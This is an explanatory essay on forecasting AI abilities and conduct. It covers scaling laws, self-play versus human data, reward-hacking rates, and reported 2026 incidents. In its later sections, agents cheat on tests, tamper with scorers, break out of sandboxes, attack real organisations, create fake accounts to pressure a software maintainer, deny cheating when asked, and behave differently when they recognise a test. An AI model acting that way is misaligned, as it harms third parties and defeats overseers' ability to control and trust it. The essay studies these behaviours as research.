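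Chance can also cause sudden jumps in measured ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, starting from hundreds of different sets of random weights, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that could not. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous metric. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. A study that trains only one network at each size can therefore find a sudden jump because one network happens to fail and the next larger one happens to succeed.

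Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layer in 80 different ways, and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. All the copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. For abilities like this, a forecast should give the probability that a training run will produce the ability, but a developer who can afford only one large run may still be surprised by the result.

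Progress on individual tasks is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Better forecasting methods may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier results. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, versus 3.56% for a standard formula, but a low average can hide a large error on a task where performance jumps.

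### Is self-generated training less regular?

Self-play in board games has produced some very regular scaling laws. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Playing strength rose smoothly with training compute, and a player with twice as much as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

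Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar laws for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. If two players have training compute *C*₁ and *C*₂, and each network is the best size for its budget, the first player's expected score is

1/(1 + (*C*₂/*C*₁)^0.55).

A player with twice its opponent's compute should score about 59%. The exponent was the same for both games, although Pentago has far more possible moves.

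But self-play does not always follow such a law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that networks trained at checkers and Oware improved with size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Anyone who had measured only the smaller networks would have forecast further improvement. In Oware, at least, the networks had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings became stronger still. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks learned these positions better but got worse at early positions, which matter more.

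For language models, the main evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. A model cannot solve more than 100% of its problems, so they used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 1.7, the value for the paper's longest run, the model makes 76% of its total gain by 2*M* and 91% by 4*M*.

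Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training of an 8-billion-parameter model (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results stayed close to the curve and levelled off near 65%. A power law like those used for pretraining, fitted to the same early data, predicted a ceiling of 100%. The researchers allow a margin of two percentage points on their estimate of the ceiling, based on three repeated runs.

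These forecasts were for new problems from the same collection as the training problems, and each applied to one training recipe. In another recipe, computing the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes became unstable and got worse with more training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested forecasts on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

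The forecast also depended on the choice of curve. An S-shaped curve and one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute often fitted the early data almost equally well. Cheng and colleagues could not have told from the early fit alone which curve to trust. The model trained on mathematics alone later stayed closer to the steady rise, while a model that also trained on coding problems levelled off. Training on the same mathematics problems also moved a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

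If the method stays the same, training on self-generated data can improve models about as predictably as training on human text. The pretraining on self-play data described earlier also followed a power law. But the language-model forecasts covered only a doubling or tripling of compute, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

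### How the trends held up in 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. For models without such training, the rate is 6 points a year.

One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Adding 6 points a year from then on gives about 150 for November 2026, and adding 14 gives about 167. The actual record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. A forecast based on the slower rate would have been 24 points too low. The move to reinforcement learning made the older trend a poor predictor, but progress since then has been fairly steady.

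Epoch AI estimated the faster trend from models released since 2024, so it was not a forecast from that year. The record was about seven points above this trend, or half a year ahead of it. The lead is closer to five points if the trend line starts from o1 or o3 instead of o1-mini. Individual scores are also uncertain by a few points, so the lead is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

A model's score on a general index can also barely change while particular abilities change greatly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may account for some of the difference, but nobody could have predicted such a jump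 from the general index.

Individual mathematical discoveries are harder still to forecast. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Earlier results did not suggest that such a large step was coming. A model's success rate on a set of open problems may help predict how many it will solve in a similar set, but not which ones.

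### Measuring models that outperform people

Forecasts of further progress need tests that leave room for higher scores, and many no longer do. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so its successors have almost no room to improve. When a model reaches the top of a benchmark, the scores can also understate its lead over other models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen older flaws in training, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%.

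Mistakes in the answer key become more important as models improve. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 30 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A weaker model that repeats those 30 mistakes and gets 20 other questions wrong scores 98%. The test then ranks the model that shares human errors above the one that has gone beyond them. To discover this, someone has to recheck the disputed answers, and that person may need to be better at the subject than the people who wrote the key.

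Comparisons with people also stop being informative. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so that baseline can no longer measure much of a later model's progress. Some small games provide a better reference point because programs can play them perfectly. Jones compared networks with a perfect Hex player on boards up to 9 by 9, and Neumann and Gros did the same with a perfect Connect Four player. No perfect player exists for Go, so researchers rate Go programs against one another, and the attack on KataGo showed that such ratings can mislead.

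In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm each new result, but it cannot measure how difficult the problem was. If people have already solved a problem, researchers can estimate how long an expert needs to solve it. They have no such estimate for an open problem, and they may not know whether a proof exists. If a model solves 9% of one set of open problems and its successor solves 15% of another, the difference could come from a better model or from easier problems.

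## Can the conduct of self-trained models be foreseen?

A forecast of ability estimates what a model could do, not what it will choose to do. Some parts of a very capable system's conduct are easier to predict than others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win.

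### Predicting moves and predicting results

Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) extended the point about a chess engine's moves to every kind of decision. Anyone who could predict all of a smarter agent's decisions could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the premise. The argument holds even if the person knows the agent's goals.

The proof rules out only exact prediction of every action. People might still predict most actions, or know that a whole class of them won't occur, as they know a chess engine won't make illegal moves. They can also use other programs to make the prediction, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about superhuman chess to people "without machine aid".

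Ilya Sutskever applied the idea to language models in a December 2024 talk. He said that a system becomes more unpredictable the more it reasons, and compared such systems to chess programs that surprise the best human players. He thought earlier deep learning had been predictable because it mostly copied human intuition.

Greater ability is only one reason a system can surprise people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than a person could still be unpredictable if it looked for solutions where people find it hard to look. This matters for systems trained on self-generated data, because training without human examples can make them different from people without making them more competent.

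Predicting the result also requires knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but nobody does this for a language model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies earned a reward, and different tendencies can earn the same one. A coding model whose goal is to make software work and one whose goal is to make the tests pass will get identical scores as long as the tests are complete. The two behave differently only when a test has a gap, so a developer cannot tell from the training scores which one they have.

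### Which side of the road?

The most direct evidence that human data makes conduct fit human expectations comes from tasks with several equally good solutions. For example, two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A program that trains against copies of itself will settle on the right in half of all training runs and on the left in the other half, and in both cases it never crashes into its copies.

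Suppose the program now drives among people, who keep right 95% of the time. It passes safely 95% of the time if it learned to keep right and 5% of the time if it learned to keep left, so the average over training runs is 50%. A program tied to human data learns to keep right and passes safely 95% of the time, although it is no better at driving.

More self-play would not help, because both conventions already earn a perfect score. Information about which convention people follow has to come from outside the self-play loop, though watching a few cars pass would be enough.

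The same problem appeared in an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints, for a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested programs that had learned by self-play. A program scored about 24 with its own copy, but averaged about 9 with human partners and scored only about 2.5 with a program from a separate run of the same training. The programs had invented private codes, in which a hint about one colour might mean "play your newest card". Programs from separate runs were as unpredictable to one another as to people, which suggests that their conduct was arbitrary rather than too advanced to follow.

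Carroll, Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. Self-play agents did very well with each other and much worse with people. In narrow kitchens, the agents often acted as if their partner would move out of the way. Agents trained with a model of human players generally did better with real people.

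Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war between seven European powers, shows a limit of self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game, played without conversation, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games. A perfect strategy is safe against anyone when there are two opposing players, but with seven, a player's success depends on which moves the others treat as friendly.

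A 2022 follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Two such agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. They averaged about 27% and 26% of the points in a game, where seven equal players would get 14% each. They ranked first and third, ahead of the agent that had learned from scratch.

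A program can sometimes work well with people without having learned their conventions. The Hanabi study also trained a program to avoid any signalling code that would fail if its partner had swapped the colours. That program used no human data and averaged about 16 points with people, compared with 9 for a program trained by ordinary self-play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with a varied group of self-play partners, including unskilled early versions. It did better with people than an agent trained with a model of human play. Training with varied partners can teach an agent to adapt, but it cannot teach arbitrary human conventions in advance, such as which side of the road people drive on.

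### The price of staying close to people

The penalty in the Diplomacy study has a simple form. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a person would take action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the action's expected value. Training looks for a policy π, a set of probabilities for the possible actions, that maximises

E[*Q*(*a*)] − λ × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

The sum measures how far the policy has moved from human behaviour, and λ sets how much that distance costs. For fixed values of *Q*, the best policy is

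π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

The policy starts from human habits and shifts towards actions with a higher value. If two actions have the same value, it keeps people's preference between them.

In the road example, suppose passing safely is worth 1 point and the program trains against its copy with this penalty. If λ is 1, the program settles on keeping right about 98% of the time. If λ is 0.1, keeping right is still stable, but so is keeping left 99.9% of the time, because the gain from matching the copy outweighs the penalty. A tie to human data must therefore be strong enough to rule out the wrong convention.

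A strong tie also suppresses good ideas that people would not have. AlphaGo estimated that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its famous move 37. Suppose such a move would raise the chance of winning by 10 percentage points over the only alternative. A program with this penalty would play it about 69% of the time if λ is 0.01, but only about 0.03% of the time if λ is 0.1. The penalty makes the program more predictable by keeping it from going far beyond human practice.

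How much the penalty weakens play depends on the task. In Go, a player doesn't need its opponent's cooperation, so a strong penalty only makes it weaker, whereas playing Diplomacy well includes fitting in with people. A moderate penalty may also preserve most of both strength and predictability. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues used a similar penalty in chess and Go. Their programs played better than pure imitators and predicted human moves at least as well.

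Research on driving has produced evidence for both sides. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained agents through self-play in simulated traffic, with a penalty for departing from human driving. The agents reached their destination 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time, while staying close to recorded human driving. They also improved on indirect measures of how well they would coordinate with people, especially where cars had to respond to one another.

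But *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) used no human driving data. Its policy practised for 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, then outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This does not contradict the road example, because human data matters less when people have already built their conventions into the environment. Here people had designed the maps, lanes and rewards, so the side to drive on was already set.

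Language models can be tied to human text in a similar way. GRPO, the training method described earlier, can penalise a model for drifting from a reference copy, which learned mainly from human text. Some developers remove this penalty. Yu and colleagues left it out of *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, because they argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

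### A character learned from human text

A language model may also keep human habits even without a penalty for departing from them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this could happen. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters by predicting their words. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. If this is right, people can predict a model's conduct partly by asking what such a character would do.

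The idea explains why narrow training can have broad effects. A model that learns to write insecure code may come to imitate someone who would write it on purpose, which fits the "toxic persona" found inside misaligned models. But the persona is only a starting point. Long reinforcement learning could change it, or leave it in place while teaching the model to act against its apparent principles.

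This is one of the concerns of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *An Alien Mind*. The essay's main argument has four steps:

1. Training repeats a simple optimisation step with enormous computing power, so developers grow an AI system more than they design it. They can study small mechanisms inside it but can't fully describe how it works as a whole.
2. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.
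3. Machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles or applies them to new cases as people would.
4. More capable systems work in situations less like their training, and no satisfactory theory predicts how they will generalise to them.

Pachocki concludes that developers find it hard to be sure how such systems will act. He does not mention the share of self-generated data in his argument. The first two steps of the argument apply equally to a model that only imitates people, and the last applies to any model used in situations very different from its training.

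Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do what someone asked, from value alignment, in which it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. Developers currently use two main kinds of methods to achieve both.

One approach is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI judge the model's actions against a written specification or constitution. This can work very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. Pachocki's example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The agents followed a rule against manipulating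 people, but in other actions they ignored the wider purpose of the rules.

The other method relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers add text that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards its better characters. Pachocki worries that even a model with good habits may learn motivated reasoning if it is trained to reach very difficult goals, bending its principles until they permit whatever works. The essay says this probably happened in recent incidents with another company's model. Days later, Anthropic named biased reasoning and recklessness as causes of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026).

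Motivated reasoning makes a model's character a poor guide to its conduct, because an observer who knew only the model's stated principles would expect it to behave better. It does not show that the model has become alien, since people also reason this way.

An opinion piece on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 objects to describing AI systems as "grown". It argues that people choose the data, the training objective and the optimiser, and can switch training off, so they may still be able to control a system that nobody can interpret. This is a fair point about responsibility, and the distinction between understanding a system and controlling it is real. But developers who make these choices and can stop training may still not know what the finished model will do.

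In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) replies similarly that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers need to predict only how a model will behave in those situations. The difficulty is identifying them before the model encounters them.

### How often models cheat

Reward hacking is a good test of whether people know a model's goal, because a model that cheats has pursued the score instead of the task. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared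 file storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates do not rise with ability. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch AI's index in November, is near the top of the table. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company. The estimates are rough, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but that range is well below Opus 5's 14.1%.

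The table shows that testers can measure conduct once a model exists, and that developers can apparently change it a great deal. The drop in cheating does not mean that people could have predicted it. Someone who expected Google's next models to behave like Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been far too pessimistic.

An earlier AISI study found smaller differences in cheating between five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into simulated systems, under rules about what they could attack. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on training techniques and not only on ability. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier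 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), so asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it cheated.

Instructions do not always have the intended effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. With a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. But the warnings made four models cheat more, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems. A developer could have predicted the average improvement, but would have needed testing to find out which models would get worse.

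Some of this conduct is easy to foresee from the model's reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the chain of thought contained an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This source of warning may weaken, as described in the section on reasoning.

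Anthropic has tested what happens when developers do little to prevent cheating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company gave a large model extensive reinforcement learning on tasks where it could score points by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on biological weapons and would tamper with its own reward. The company considers this a plausible result of ordinary training without Anthropic's precautions.

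This experiment supports part of a warning by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Anthropic experiment shows that such training can produce dangerous conduct well beyond the original tasks. It gives no basis for estimating when a takeover might happen or how likely it is, so those parts of the warning remain Christiano's judgement.

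### The incident of July 2026

A week after the cheating study came out, AISI's own testers encountered conduct they had not foreseen. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a routine test on 28 July. AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

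Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a test that left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

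Some of this was foreseeable. AISI already knew that models attacked systems outside their task, and a mistake in the setup had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. But Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the actions "were to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to forbid a model with alignment training from manipulating people. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did not manipulate people, so one model's conduct would have been a misleading guide to the other's.

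At a rate of 9 in 43, ten trial runs under the same conditions would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. Testing can replace prediction when bad conduct is common and the test resembles real use. It is much less reliable when bad conduct is rare. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time.

AISI later replayed the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its answers about harm did not predict its actions. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was greatest in Mythos 5.

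Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but their output also more often stated that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the lower rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave in real use. The same doubt applies to low scores on any test that a model can recognise.

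Incidents this serious seem to be uncommon. After Claude models broke into real systems in four earlier cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In most of those transcripts, though, the model had no chance to do such a thing, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do it if it could. In all four break-ins, Claude was being tested and had been told, falsely, that it was in a simulation without internet access.

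### Separating self-generated data from everything else

Models trained mainly on human material also surprise their developers. In February 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning models, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. This conduct was recognisable, because human text contains plenty of jealousy and threats, but even someone who had read all the chatbot's training data could not have predicted which of many possible characters it would adopt in a long conversation.

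All the language models in these incidents and tests first learned from human text and then went through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Their developers do not disclose how much of the training data each model generated itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, was trained on more or less of its own data than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest. The models also differ in their rewards, tools, safety training and ability, and any of these could account for a difference in conduct.

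The game experiments deliberately vary human data, and they show that it helps when people and programs need to share a convention. They provide little evidence about whether an agent will cheat or break into a computer. Anthropic's experiment with hackable rewards is more relevant to those concerns, but it tested the effect of bad grading rather than the effect of self-generated data, because the model would have trained on its own attempts under good grading too.

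A direct test would train several copies of one base model on the same problems, with the same grader and amount of training. Some copies would learn from human solutions and others from their own, and the researchers would match their final ability as closely as possible. Forecasters would then predict what each copy would do in unfamiliar situations, without having seen it there. Larger errors about the self-taught copies would be evidence that self-generated data itself makes conduct harder to foresee. None of the studies above made that comparison.
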